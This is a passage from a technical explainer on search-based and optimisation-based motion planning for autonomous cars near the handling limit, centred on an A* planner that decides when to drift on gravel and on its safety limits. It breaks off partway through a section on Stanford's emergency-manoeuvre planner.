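# Search-based motion planning for aggressive autonomous driving, and its safety, testing and liability

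## Tyre grip, motion planning and two meanings of aggressive driving

In an automated car, software steers, brakes and accelerates. The motion planning part of that software computes where the car should be over the next few seconds. In ordinary traffic, the car uses a small share of the force its tyres could supply. Researchers have also built planners for manoeuvres that use nearly all of it, such as sliding through a gravel bend, driving a fast lap of a race track, or swerving around something that has just appeared in the lane. Engineers often call this aggressive driving. Other road users call a car aggressive when it pushes into a small gap, which may need very little grip.

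### From sensors to steering

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook based on a Stanford course, describes an autonomous robot's work as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. In a car, perception software turns raw data from cameras, radar and laser scanners into an estimate of the car's own motion and of the objects around it. *A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles* (Paden, Čáp and colleagues, 2016) divides the decision-making that follows into four layers. A route planner picks the roads. A behavioural layer picks a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, that suits the traffic and the rules. The motion planner turns the manoeuvre into an exact movement, and a feedback controller compares that with the car's actual movement and corrects the steering, throttle and brakes.

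The layers run at different rates, with the controller usually much faster than the planner. At high speed, the car can travel a worrying distance between plans. *Autonomous Vehicles on the Edge* (2022), a survey of driverless racing by Johannes Betz and colleagues, includes a planner that ran on a full-size electric race car at up to 223 km/h and produced 16.8 plans per second. At that speed, the car travels 3.7 m between plans.

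The planner sends the controller either a path or a trajectory. A path is a line on the ground. A trajectory also specifies when the car should reach each point. Formally, it is a function π(t) that gives the car's position and heading at every time t from 0 to the planning horizon T. Near the limits of grip, a path alone is not much use because a curve that is easy at 40 km/h may be physically impossible at 80 km/h.

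### The friction circle

A car changes speed or direction only through the forces between its tyres and the road. The friction coefficient μ is the largest horizontal force a tyre can give, divided by the load pressing it down. It is roughly 0.9 on dry asphalt and may be 0.3 on packed snow. For a car of mass m on a level road the load is mg, so the largest horizontal force is μmg. Dividing by the mass gives a limit on acceleration:

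√(ax² + ay²) ≤ μg

Here ax is acceleration along the car (braking or speeding up), ay is sideways acceleration (turning), and g is 9.81 m/s². On a graph of ay against ax, the accelerations available to the car fill a disc of radius μg, called the friction circle. Mass cancels out, so to a first approximation a heavy car and a light one on the same tyres have the same limit.

Braking and turning share the tyres' grip, which on dry asphalt limits total acceleration to μg, or about 8.8 m/s². A driver who brakes at 6 m/s² in the middle of a bend has √(8.8² − 6²), or about 6.5 m/s², left for turning. Braking at 8 m/s² leaves only 3.7 m/s². In either case, a car that was cornering at 7 m/s² runs wide.

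The circle also sets the speed at which a car can take a bend. Moving at speed v around a curve of radius R takes a sideways acceleration of v²/R. If the car neither brakes nor accelerates, all the grip is available for turning, and the highest possible speed is

v = √(μgR)

For a radius of 50 m, this gives about 21 m/s (76 km/h) at μ = 0.9 and about 12 m/s (44 km/h) at μ = 0.3, so a car with a third of the grip can still corner at 58 per cent of the speed. Reduced grip has a larger effect on braking distance, v²/(2μg), which is inversely proportional to μ at a given speed. From 21 m/s, the car needs 25 m to stop on the dry road and 75 m on the snow.

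Real tyres don't follow the circle exactly. A tyre under twice the load gives somewhat less than twice the force, so a car loses a little total grip when cornering shifts weight onto its outer wheels. A race car's wings press it down harder as it goes faster, which enlarges the circle. *Trajectory Planning and Control near the Limits* (Piccinini, Zambiasi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses acceleration limits that vary with speed. The largest uncertainty on a public road is μ, which the car has to estimate and which can change from one metre to the next.

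### Side-slip, understeer and drift

A tyre produces sideways force only when it points slightly away from its direction of travel. The angle between the two is the tyre's slip angle. On asphalt, the force at first rises almost in proportion to this angle. It reaches its maximum, the handling limit, at around 6 to 10 degrees for ordinary car tyres, and then declines.

Below the grip limit, steering more makes the car turn more. If the front tyres reach their maximum force before the rear ones, turning the wheel further only increases the front slip angle, which adds no force and may reduce it, so the car runs wide. This is called understeer. A driver or controller that assumes a linear relation between steering and turning will wrongly respond by steering even more. Gammelli and colleagues warn more generally that a linear model describes a system only near the motion around which it was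 derived, and that a controller built on that model may destabilise the system further away.

If the rear tyres reach their maximum grip first, the tail swings outwards (oversteer). The side-slip angle, between where the car points and where it is moving, becomes large. Without correction, the car usually spins. A skilled driver can hold the car in a drift at this large angle by steering against the rotation and adjusting the throttle. Because of the friction circle, drive force at the rear wheels uses up grip that would otherwise hold the tail in, so the throttle works as a second steering control. In a steady drift, the speed, side-slip angle and rate of rotation stay constant, but the balance is unstable and needs continual correction.

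Drifting mostly wastes grip on dry asphalt, but it can increase grip on gravel. In *Search-Based Task and Motion Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Ajanović, Regolin and colleagues (2023) use a standard tyre formula with constants for gravel. For a wheel that rolls without braking or driving, those constants give a friction coefficient of about 0.17 at a slip angle of 10 degrees and about 0.56 at 45 degrees, close to the peak of 0.6. A car that stays in line with its direction of travel can't use most of that force, which helps to explain why rally drivers drift and why Ajanović and colleagues wrote an A* planner that can choose to drift.

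### How planners compute a trajectory

Finding the best possible motion for a car among obstacles is, in general, intractable. Paden and colleagues cite a proof that the path-planning version is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems, and moving obstacles make it harder still. Practical planners therefore approximate, trading off how accurately they model the car, how far ahead they plan and how long they take to compute.

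Graph search builds the trajectory out of motion primitives, short pieces of motion that the car can actually perform. From the current state, the program tries each primitive, then each continuation of each result. A* search limits how many plans it explores by always extending the partial plan with the lowest value of f = g + h, where g (not gravity here) is the cost so far and h, the heuristic, is an estimate of the cost still to come. If h never overestimates, the result is the best plan that the primitives allow. Search can therefore compare very different options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, without getting stuck on the one it tried first. However, the number of possible plans grows quickly with each step. With ten primitives per step, there are 100 million possible eight-step plans. A good heuristic avoids most of them, but a more detailed car model adds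 variables to every state, and a longer horizon adds steps. Designers usually respond with fewer and coarser primitives, which restricts the motions that the search can find.

Numerical optimisation starts from one guess at the whole trajectory and adjusts it, little by little, until no small change lowers the cost. The motion can take any smooth shape, and the friction circle enters directly as a constraint. The weakness is that the answer is only locally best. An optimiser that starts with a trajectory to the left of an obstacle will normally end with a better trajectory to the left, even if the right-hand side was clear, and so some designs use a coarse graph search to supply the first guess. In cars, optimisation mostly takes the form of model predictive control (MPC). At each instant the program chooses the next N control inputs u₀, …, u_N₋₁ so as to minimise

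ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(x_N₋₁, u_N₋₁) + V(x_N)

where x_k is the predicted state after k steps, ℓ is the cost of each step and V is the cost of the final state. A model of the car links each state to the next. The car carries out u₀ only. Then the program measures the new state and solves the whole problem again, so that errors don't accumulate. Chemical engineers developed the method in the 1970s for plants that changed slowly; robots now run it tens or hundreds of times per second.

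A short horizon is dangerous in MPC. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a car approaches an obstacle at speed, but the horizon is too short for the obstacle to affect the plan, and by the time braking starts no solution exists. At 21 m/s, a two-second horizon reaches 42 m ahead. By the figures above, this is ample on dry asphalt, where the car stops in 25 m, but at μ = 0.3 it needs 75 m. If it starts braking 42 m from the obstacle, it will hit it at about 14 m/s. The usual remedy is to require every plan to end in a state from which the car can stay safe. A longer horizon also helps, but it enlarges the optimisation problem, as does a model that stays accurate near the handling limit.

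Sampling planners generate many candidate trajectories, discard those that leave the road or hit something, and keep the best-scoring one of the rest. Because each candidate needs only a forward simulation, the car model can be complicated, and a computer can simulate many candidates in parallel. One planner for model race cars in *Autonomous Vehicles on the Edge* generated its candidates from a grid of speeds and steering angles. Ajanović and colleagues object that this exhaustive approach works only over short horizons, and only where grip is high enough for the car to switch quickly from one constant speed to another. Other planners sample at random and grow a tree of reachable states. They tend to find a usable trajectory quickly, but the basic versions don't guarantee a good one. In practice, sampling overlaps with graph search, since many planners sample motions and then search among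 them.

More recent overviews such as *OpenSCvx* (2026) count learning as a separate family of methods. A neural network may produce the motion directly or, as *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes, support a classical planner. Learning is attractive because most of the computing happens before the car moves. In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues trained networks on simulated race-car overtaking and tested them on a one-tenth-scale car at a model intersection. A network needed 0.2 milliseconds per decision, against 13.2 for an MPC with a simplified car model. In ten head-on trials, the better network avoided six collisions and the MPC avoided one. When the other car came from the side, the difference was one trial in ten. Sivashangaran and colleagues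 attribute the head-on result to computing delay. Delay seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the tests ran at 1 m/s, and a car at that speed moves 1.3 cm in 13.2 milliseconds. The MPC's ten-step horizon or its simple model may have mattered more.

### Limit driving and assertive driving

Limit driving means driving at or near the handling limit, for whatever purpose. Assertive driving means taking small gaps, driving faster or taking priority from other road users. Limit driving concerns physics rather than conduct towards people, so a car can do either kind without the other.

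A driverless race car alone on a track, like those that run in Abu Dhabi, does limit driving without affecting other drivers. An impatient robotaxi is assertive. If it pulls out in front of an approaching car at 3 m/s², it uses about a third of the grip of a dry road, and the risk comes from the other driver having to react. Tesla sells driving modes that differ in how assertive they are. Assertive driving can also become limit driving on a slippery road, because at μ = 0.3 the same 3 m/s² is slightly more than the tyres can give.

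An emergency swerve can take a car to the limit of its tyre grip without being assertive driving. *Spatial Envelope MPC* (2025) describes a controller that takes the tyres to their limit to avoid an obstacle and, during the same manoeuvre, slows the car to 20 m/s so that a human driver can take over again. Slowing the car makes the task harder because braking and steering share the same friction circle.

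At higher speeds, a car can avoid an obstacle in less distance by swerving than by braking. A car treated as a point, with full grip on dry asphalt, takes about 0.67 seconds to move 2 m sideways at any speed. The distance it needs to swerve is therefore proportional to its speed, while its braking distance grows with the square of its speed. Braking takes less distance below about 12 m/s, but at 21 m/s the swerve needs 14 m and the stop 25 m. A real car needs more room to swerve because its tyres take time to build up force and it has to straighten afterwards, but swerving still takes less distance at higher speeds.

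Whether that advantage makes the car safer depends on how people use it. An operator can keep the car's speed at 21 m/s and save the swerve for when it is too late to brake. Or the operator can reason that the same planner can avoid an obstacle 25 m away, and let the car travel at 37 m/s, the speed at which the swerve takes the full 25 m. Braking from that speed takes 78 m, so the car cannot avoid the obstacle if the next lane is occupied. The owners of any system that can drive at the limit face the same choice between added safety and higher speed with smaller margins.

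Some evidence supports the safety gain. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 1,880 simulations of a T-junction, varying speed, warning time and friction. Evasive steering avoided 81 per cent of the collisions, and the mean impact speed was 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone. The analysis assumes that the car's sensors detect the hazard. It also treats speed as given, so it can't account for an operator who drives faster because the car can swerve.

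Racers use the gain to go faster. Piccinini and colleagues raised the acceleration limits in the plan for a one-tenth-scale car until the car crashed into the track boundary. They then added a program that continually recalculated the speed as the car drove, which let it complete the faster plan and cut its best lap from 6.64 to 6.09 seconds. Keeping the original limits would have meant a lap of 6.23 seconds but left more grip in reserve. Racers have no reason to keep that reserve, but a company that runs cars on public roads has to choose between the extra speed and the extra grip.

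## An A* search that decides when a car should drift

The fastest lap on gravel involves drifting on some stretches and not on others. *Search-Based Motion Planning for Performance Autonomous Driving* (Ajanović, Regolin and colleagues, 2019) presents an A* planner that makes this choice while the car is moving. In 2023, Ajanović and colleagues made the planner's code faster, compared its laps with laps driven without drifting, and tested it with controllers that follow its plans. Both versions try to minimize lap time on an empty gravel track and have been tested only in simulation.

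### Why choosing when to drift is hard

Earlier drift planners mostly used a fixed sequence of stages. You and Tsiotras (2018) split a bend into three stages, in which the car turns in, holds a steady slide and drives out straight. Zhang and colleagues (2018) also divided the road ahead into three regions, found a path through each and joined the paths. This works for a single bend with straight road on either side. In an S-bend, however, the car leaves the first bend already entering the second. Its speed and position at that moment determine whether it can drift through the second bend at all, so taking the first bend more slowly may make the pair faster. A rule that treats each bend separately doesn't account for that trade-off or define where one bend's stages should end and the next bend's begin.

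If a planner divides the next few seconds into eight steps, and the car can drive nearly straight, drift left or drift right in each one, there are 3⁸, or 6,561, possible sequences. Most are useless, but the planner can't rule them out from the list of choices alone. A drift that begins at step five is possible only if the first four steps bring the car to that point at a suitable speed and angle. To check this, the planner has to compute the motion, which it can't do until it has picked a sequence. Roboticists call this kind of problem task and motion planning. Graph search suits it because each partial plan contains both the choices made so far and the exact motion that results from them.

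### Two models of the same car

The planner describes the car with six numbers: its position x and y, its heading ψ, its speed v, its side-slip angle β and its yaw rate r, which is how fast the heading changes. Time is a seventh dimension of the search. Position follows directly from the other numbers:

dx/dt = v cos(ψ + β), dy/dt = v sin(ψ + β)

Predicting how v, β and r will change in a drift is the hard part, because they depend on tyre forces that are far from proportional to slip, and the motion is unstable. A planner that tried steering and throttle inputs on the full model would spend much of its time simulating spins, and it would need an enormous number of samples to cover six dimensions. Ajanović and colleagues replace the full model with two simpler ones, each accurate in part of the range.

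For cornering, the planner uses a table of steady drifts, which a computer works out before the car moves. Each entry satisfies the conditions for a steady drift:

dv/dt = dβ/dt = dr/dt = 0, with r = v/R

where R is the radius of the circle. At 9 m/s on a 15 m radius, for example, the car turns at 0.6 radians (34 degrees) per second. The program fixes a steering angle and an amount of rear-wheel slip, solves the equations and records the resulting v, β and r. It repeats this for many inputs and radii and interpolates between the results. The outcome is a surface v = f(β, r), which the authors call the equilibrium states manifold. Once the planner has picked a side-slip angle and a yaw rate, the surface supplies the speed, and two companion surfaces supply the steering and wheel slip that hold the car there.

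Each entry in the table describes a perfectly circular path. Because race tracks aren't perfect circles, the planner moves gradually between neighbouring entries, which slightly breaks the condition that v, β and r stay constant. Limits on how much these values may change per step keep the error small. The limits were set by experiment, by raising them until the trajectories became infeasible. The method also relies on a feedback controller that can hold the car in each steady drift if the car starts close enough to that state.

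For near-straight driving, the planner uses a bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. It treats sideways tyre force as proportional to slip angle. At the front axle the force is

F = −C(β + l·r/v − δ)

where C is the tyre's stiffness, l is the distance from the centre of mass to the axle and δ is the steering angle. The expression in brackets is the front tyre's slip angle. The formula is accurate only while β and r are both small.

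A third component, the mode-feasibility map, determines which model applies at each combination of side-slip angle and yaw rate. The planner may use drifting primitives wherever the table of steady drifts has entries, and the bicycle model in a small box around the origin. Where the two areas overlap, it tries both. A car that changes from a left-hand drift to a right-hand one passes through the box, so an S-bend needs no special rule.

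### How the search builds a plan

As in any A* search, the program keeps extending the partial plan with the lowest f = g + h. It discards continuations that leave the road. To extend a plan that ends in a drift, the program finds the corresponding point on the manifold and samples the steady drifts around it, more densely near the point. It then simulates a smooth transition to each. For each sample, the program chooses only two numbers, β and r, instead of a trajectory through seven dimensions. It skips circles tighter than 10 m and speed changes that would need more braking than the surface allows. If the bicycle model applies, the program also tries combinations of steering angle and wheel slip. One partial plan can have up to about 100 successors.

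The program covers the car's outline with circles to check whether the car stays on the road. On a 10 m wide track, the centre of a circle with a 1 m radius must stay within 4 m of the centre line.

With 100 successors per step, there are 100 million possible four-step plans. The planner reduces this number with a method called hybrid A*. *A Multi-Heuristic Search-based Motion Planning for Automated Parking* (2023) traces the method to Stanford University's entry in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars. An ordinary grid search divides the space of states into cells and rounds every state to its cell. If the cells are 1 m wide, rounding can move the car by half a metre at each step, so the next piece of motion starts from a place the car will not reach. After several steps, the car can no longer drive the plan. Hybrid A* uses the cells only to compare plans. When two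 partial plans end in the same cell, it keeps the better one and continues from that plan's exact state.

Each node in the search therefore stores 20 numbers. Six identify its cell, six identify the cell it came from, and six record how far the exact state lies from the cell's reference point. The last two are f and g, where g is the cost so far.

Two states in the same cell are similar but not identical, so this pruning may keep one that is going slightly too fast for the next bend and discard one that could have made it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Path Planning* (2024) notes that hybrid A* is not guaranteed to find the best path, or any path, even when one exists. In one planning task in *Incremental Generalized Hybrid A** (Talia, Salzman and Srinivasa, 2025), the search found no path with coarse cells, and with very fine cells it did about three times as much work as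 with medium ones without finding a better path. No single cell size is right for fast vehicles, because a half-second step covers 2.5 m at 5 m/s and 10 m at 20 m/s.

Ajanović and colleagues varied the cell size over 50 simulated laps. Lap times improved only marginally once the grid had more than about 700,000 cells, which suggests that a grid of that size was fine enough for that track. Race planners can't always search at such a fine resolution. *Hierarchical Time-Optimal Planning for Multi-Vehicle Racing* (2023) describes an earlier method whose graph search was practical only on a coarse graph, which made its driving too conservative.

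The planner repeats the search at regular intervals, as MPC does. Because a search takes time, it starts from the car's predicted state at the end of the search, and the car follows the old plan in the meantime. If the program allows 100 milliseconds for the search and the car travels at 15 m/s, the new plan begins 1.5 m ahead. The method works only if planning time has an upper limit and the car is close to its predicted state when the new plan takes over.

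### An optimistic estimate, worked through

A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining cost. To see why A* needs an admissible heuristic, suppose the search has found a complete plan with a cost of 30, but there is another with a cost of 25. Some unfinished part of the better plan is still on the list. If h doesn't overestimate, the f of that part is at most 25, so the search will extend it before accepting the plan that costs 30. If h were too high, that part might have an f of 32, and the search would stop with the worse plan.

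The gravel planner maximises the distance that the car covers along the road in a fixed time. Ajanović and colleagues treat this as equivalent to minimising lap time, although a plan that ends far along the road but badly placed for the next bend would also score well. Because the planner maximises distance, an admissible estimate must never be too short. They assume that the car accelerates as hard as it can along the centre line to its top speed, then holds that speed.

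A car that starts at 10 m/s and accelerates at its maximum of 4 m/s² reaches its top speed of 20 m/s after 2.5 seconds, having covered 10 × 2.5 + ½ × 4 × 2.5² = 37.5 m. In the remaining 1.5 seconds of a 4-second horizon it covers another 30 m, for a total of 67.5 m. A* works with costs, so the estimated cost can be the distance lost compared with driving at 20 m/s throughout, which is 80 − 67.5 = 12.5 m.

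After one second of one plan, the car has accelerated to 14 m/s and covered 12 m, and it could still total 67.5 m. In another plan, it has braked at 4 m/s² for a bend, slowed to 6 m/s and covered 8 m. It can cover at most 36 m in the last three seconds, for a total of 44 m. The search extends the accelerating plan first. If the bend is too tight for that speed, the search has to keep trying continuations of that plan until none that stays on the road could still beat 44 m. The estimate ignores bends, so it helps least just before a tight corner, where the decision to drift matters most.

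The estimate can also be slightly too short, because a car on the inside of a bend follows a shorter path than the centre line. Sharma, Goh and Djeumou (2026), in *Reference-Free, Long-Horizon Trajectory Optimization for Aggressive Autonomous Driving in Milliseconds*, account for this by dividing the car's speed along the road by 1 − κe, where κ is the curvature of the road and e is the distance from the centre line towards the inside. At 20 m/s and μ = 0.6, the tightest circle a car can hold has a radius of 68 m. If the car drives that circle 3 m inside the centre line, it progresses along the centre line at 20.9 m/s, and in 1.5 seconds it gains 31.3 m rather than the estimated 30 m. Multiplying the estimate by the largest possible value of 1/(1 − κe) would remove the error.

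The heuristic departs much further from admissibility by design. It adds penalties for rapid changes in speed, side-slip angle or yaw rate, for driving near the edge of the road, and for nodes with few siblings, meaning few other feasible continuations from the same state. Smooth plans are easier for a controller to follow. Distance from the edge leaves room for error, which matters on gravel, whereas the fastest line on a high-grip road runs right along the edge. The sibling penalty steers the search away from places where only a few motions keep the car on the road.

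Suppose one plan covers 46 m close to the edge of the road, with a penalty worth 5 m, and another covers 43 m in the middle with no penalty. The search scores them at 41 and 43 and chooses the second. The car loses 3 m of progress over four seconds but gains room for steering errors. If no node's penalty exceeded 5 m, ordinary A* would lose at most 5 m compared with the plan that covers the most distance. No such limit is available for this planner, because the paper lists the penalties without their weights and the pruning in hybrid A* can cause further losses.

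### Results in simulation

The test track was 10 m wide and combined left and right bends of different radii. The planner chose a side-slip angle above 0.4 radians (23 degrees) on four stretches of each lap. The average speed was about 15 m/s, compared with about 8 m/s when the drifting mode was off.

A C++ version ran on an ordinary computer with an Intel i5 processor. The median planning time was 13.75 milliseconds and the mean was 22.95. Every search finished within 100 milliseconds, which is fast enough to replan ten times per second. The median search explored 716 nodes and none explored more than 3,500, a tiny fraction of the possible plans.

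The experiments also included 139 laps with different numbers of steps in a plan. Computing time rose exponentially with the number of steps, while lap time showed no clear trend. With fewer than four steps, the car could not complete a lap without losing control. The horizon stayed the same length in seconds, so having fewer steps made each step longer without reducing how far ahead the car planned. With a 4-second horizon, three steps would last 1.33 seconds each, and a car at 15 m/s would travel 20 m on a single choice of motion.

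In the main tests, the simulated car followed every plan perfectly. The 2023 paper adds a more realistic test on one difficult curve, using a full nonlinear model of the car and two controllers: a path follower for near-straight driving and a drift controller developed at Stanford. After about four seconds, the system switched to the drift controller, and the car drifted through the bend. It did not match the planned speed and angles exactly, but it stayed close to the planned line. This is evidence that a controller can follow the plans, but the test covered only one curve, and the simulated gravel behaved as the planner assumed.

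It is uncertain how close the plans come to the best possible lap. The 2019 paper calls them "sub-optimal", while the 2023 paper calls them close to optimal. Both cite U-turns with a radius of 15 m, where the planned trajectories are similar in shape to those that Tavernini and colleagues (2013) computed offline by optimising the whole bend. The similar shape doesn't establish that the planned trajectories are about as fast.

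### What the comparison without drifting proves

Ajanović and colleagues tried to compare their planner with two published ones, but after many attempts they could not get either to complete the gravel circuit. They instead compared it with a version of itself that had the drifting mode disabled. Because the two versions are otherwise the same, the difference of 7 m/s must come from the drifting mode. The comparison does not show whether search is better than optimisation or learning, because it included neither.

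It also doesn't show that drifting is nearly twice as fast as good driving without a drift, because disabling the mode removes the whole table of steady cornering and leaves only motions in the range where tyre force is proportional to slip angle. That is a severe handicap on this gravel, where the tyres grip best at the large slip angles of a drift. In the paper's tyre formula, the friction coefficient is only about 0.33 at a slip angle of 20 degrees, and it keeps rising until about 70 degrees.

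Cornering speed is proportional to √μ, so an increase in μ from 0.17 at a slip angle of 10 degrees to 0.56 at 45 degrees raises it by a factor of 1.8. This is close to the ratio of about 1.9 between the two average speeds. The agreement may be partly luck, because a lap also includes straights, but it suggests that the tyre formula accounts for most of the gap. By the same reasoning, a planner that could use slip angles up to 20 degrees, just below the paper's threshold for a drift, might average about 11 m/s and would have been a more informative baseline.

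A car can also drive in a state between gripping and drifting. In *Vehicle Drift Emergence* (2026), a controller explored the limits of its tyres over repeated laps and moved gradually from gripping to drifting. The paper counts a drift only if it lasts at least 0.3 seconds, and by its definition the controller first drifted on lap 11. Changing the minimum to 0.2 seconds moved the first drift to lap 10, and changing it to 0.5 seconds moved it to lap 12, so the boundary depends partly on the definition. At one corner with μ = 0.60, this controller and one adapted from racing took similar paths, but with side-slip angles of 15.7 and 4.5 degrees respectively.

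Other studies give better support to the general claim that drifting is fast on loose surfaces. Tavernini and colleagues found that the quickest way through a low-grip bend with the highest exit speed involves drifting. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning*, used numerical optimisation to plan the fastest lap at μ = 0.6, with side-slip angles of up to 30 degrees, and also obtained laps with drifts. For obstacle avoidance, Sharma and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the on-and-off comparison, in which they kept the full car model and only forbade drifting. In their scenario at 90 km/h, the optimiser found no way around the obstacles without drifting, but found one in 72 milliseconds when drifting was allowed. They chose this single scenario to require a drift, so it shows that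 such cases exist but not how common they are.

### What could go wrong on a real road

The planner assumes that the friction between tyres and road is known and constant. Suppose the table is based on μ = 0.6 and the car enters a 15 m radius bend at 9.4 m/s, the highest speed possible at that friction. If the gravel is looser and μ is only 0.5, the tightest turn the car can make at that speed has a radius of 18 m. After a quarter turn, the car is 3 m further out than planned. On a 10 m wide track, it stays on the road if the planned path ran down the middle, but not if the path ran 2 m outside the middle. Replanning only partly helps, because each new search starts from the car's measured state but uses the same table, which contains drifts that the tyres can't sustain on the looser gravel.

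Later researchers have worked on this weakness. *A Learning-based Planning and Control Framework for Inertia Drift Vehicles* (2025) points out that steady drifts are hard to calculate accurately because the equations are highly nonlinear and conditions vary. The planner in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) learns the road's friction, and a separate filter adjusts its plans to keep the car within a safe range. The gravel planner also needs an accurate map and an accurate estimate of the car's position, and Zhao and colleagues note that search-based drift planning depends on precise information about the road's curvature.

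The track is also empty. Since time is already one of the search dimensions, the planner could in principle check its plans against moving vehicles. It would need a prediction of where they will go, and they may change course in response to a car sliding towards them. The paper suggests treating a race as a game against opponents and acknowledges that this could take more computing.

The limit on computing time is more troubling for safety. To keep each search short, the program stops after a certain number of nodes and returns the partial plan that gets closest to the horizon. Ajanović and colleagues present this as an advantage because the next search can improve on a poor plan, and on an easy stretch it probably will. But the program runs out of nodes when good plans are hard to find, so the car gets its shortest plans in the most difficult places. If a search with a 4-second horizon gets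 only halfway, its plan covers 40 m at 20 m/s. Stopping from that speed at μ = 0.6 takes 34 m in a straight line, and more if the car has to turn while braking.

A plan that reaches the horizon may still end badly because the planner, like short-horizon MPC, doesn't check that the car can stay on the road afterwards. The sibling penalty makes this less likely by favouring states with many ways to continue, but a large enough gain in distance can outweigh it. A guarantee would need something like a fail-safe trajectory that the car can always fall back on.

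Researchers have since obtained a guarantee of this type for one drifting manoeuvre. *Goal-Reaching Trajectory Design Near Danger with Piecewise Affine Reach-avoid Computation* (2024) describes a method that computes trajectories for drift parking, in which the car slides sideways into a space, and proves that they reach the goal without a collision. According to the paper, no earlier method could do this. Parking has a fixed goal and a short duration, so extending the proof to a whole lap of changing bends would be much harder.

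### Search near the limit since 2023

Search has advanced since 2023, mainly in off-road driving. Talia and colleagues addressed the problem of cell size. When two plans end in the same cell, their program sets the worse one aside instead of deleting it, and can bring it back when the search moves to smaller cells. To reach the best path, their method needed about one sixth as many expansions as an improved hybrid A* that restarts at each cell size. They also ran it on a physical one-tenth-scale off-road car, aiming to replan three or four times per second on a small onboard computer that also ran the perception and control software. But the car drove at about 2 m/s, and the model in their off-road planning tests assumes no side-slip, so this was not a test of drifting.

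*Terrain-Aware Kinodynamic Planning with Efficiently Adaptive State Lattices for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) adds speed limits for slopes and rough ground to a graph search, partly to prevent rollovers. Its planner found more efficient routes than an earlier version in 84 per cent of 2,093 planning problems taken from real drives by a Warthog, a wheeled off-road robot. This result compares planned routes, not driving at the limit of grip.

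*Consecutive Inertia Drift of Autonomous RC Car via Primitive-based Planning* (2023) comes closest to a physical test of drifting primitives. A radio-controlled car swung from a drift in one direction to a drift in the other, using a planner that chose among stored motions 100 times per second. The planner could run this fast because it picked each motion with simple geometry and did not search through sequences. *A Learning-based Planning and Control Framework for Inertia Drift Vehicles* argues that this sort of planning often makes the car lose speed, especially between sharp turns in opposite directions, and uses a learning method to find the best moment to switch drifts.

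Other planners now avoid stored motions. Sharma and colleagues argue that a fixed library is brittle in situations its designers didn't foresee. Their optimiser uses the full car model and has no separate drifting mode, so it includes a drift whenever one helps. It computed plans for 260 m of road in as little as 55 milliseconds, which weakens the main reason for using two simplified models, that the full model took too long. They still use steady-state motion, but as the optimiser's first guess instead of a set of manoeuvres to choose from. An optimiser can still settle on a plan that is only locally best, and searching over different sequences of drifts can help guard against that.

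They also tested in a simulator, as did Zhao and colleagues. *Sideslip-Conditioned Drift Trajectory Planning with Flow Matching and Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a learned planner that can drift more or less strongly on request, but leaves real vehicles to future work. In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues did take a full-size off-road vehicle to the limits of its mobility. Their planner uses MPC and lets tyres leave the ground as long as the vehicle won't roll over. None of these projects used graph search to plan the motion of a full-size car at the handling limit.

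## Stanford's test cars: emergency manoeuvres by numerical optimisation

Researchers have used numerical optimisation to drive full-size cars at the handling limit on real tracks. Much of this work comes from Chris Gerdes, a professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford University, and colleagues, who race and drift automated cars in the hope of making ordinary ones safer. They argue that a car able to use all its grip can avoid crashes that other cars can't. In a doctoral thesis on Stanford's drifting car, Goh (2019) adds that a car that stays under control beyond the limit, while its tyres slide, can choose from more manoeuvres and so avoid accidents in more situations.

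The argument is strongest on slippery roads, where even gentle braking can take a car to the limit of its grip. Software that works only well below that limit is of little use once the car starts to slide. In an announcement by Toyota Research Institute (2024), which works with Stanford on drifting, Gerdes compares the physics of drifting to that of driving on snow or ice.

### Braking and swerving from 30 m/s

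Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on dry asphalt, where its tyres can give 8.8 m/s², and something blocks its lane. To stop, it needs

v²/(2a) = 30²/(2 × 8.8) ≈ 51 m

Alternatively, it can move 2 m sideways. To end with no sideways speed, it accelerates sideways over the first metre and decelerates over the second, which takes

t = 2√(d/a) = 2√(2/8.8) ≈ 0.95 s

In that time the car travels 29 m. (The shorter time of 0.67 seconds given earlier for a 2 m swerve leaves the car still crossing the road at about 6 m/s.)

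If the same car is limited to 3.5 m/s², a plausible ceiling for passengers' comfort, it needs 129 m to stop and 45 m to sidestep. When an obstacle appears 32 m ahead, the car can't stop in time even with full grip. With full grip it can finish sidestepping by the time it reaches the obstacle, but under the comfort limit it will have moved only 1.65 m sideways.

The same figures are less favourable to limit driving. The comfortable sidestep takes 45 m and the full-grip stop takes 51 m, so at this speed being willing to swerve gently helps more than braking perfectly. Full grip shortens the stop by 78 m but the sidestep by only 17 m, because stopping distance is inversely proportional to acceleration, while sidestep distance is inversely proportional to the square root of acceleration.

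The example assumes that the next lane is empty. It also ignores reaction time, which adds 3 m to every distance for each tenth of a second. It ends with the car in the next lane at full speed, when a real car would still have to settle and follow the road.

Perhaps the largest omission is the time tyre force takes to build up. *From the Racetrack to the Road* (Subosits and Gerdes, 2019) capped the rate of change of its test car's sideways acceleration at 19 m/s³. With that cap, the full-grip sidestep takes 1.5 seconds and 45 m, and the acceleration peaks at 7.1 m/s², without reaching the grip limit. The comfortable version takes 51 m, so full grip may save only about 6 m in a swerve on a dry, straight road. It should matter more when the car has to brake, is already cornering hard, or is on a slippery road.

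### Replanning in 20 milliseconds

Subosits and Gerdes's planner deals with an obstacle that appears while the car is already cornering hard. The car starts with a precomputed trajectory, such as a racing line. When something blocks that path, the planner computes changes to the car's speed and sideways position at 30 points, spaced a third of a second apart, so the plan reaches 10 seconds ahead. A separate program must first decide whether the car should pass on the left or the right.

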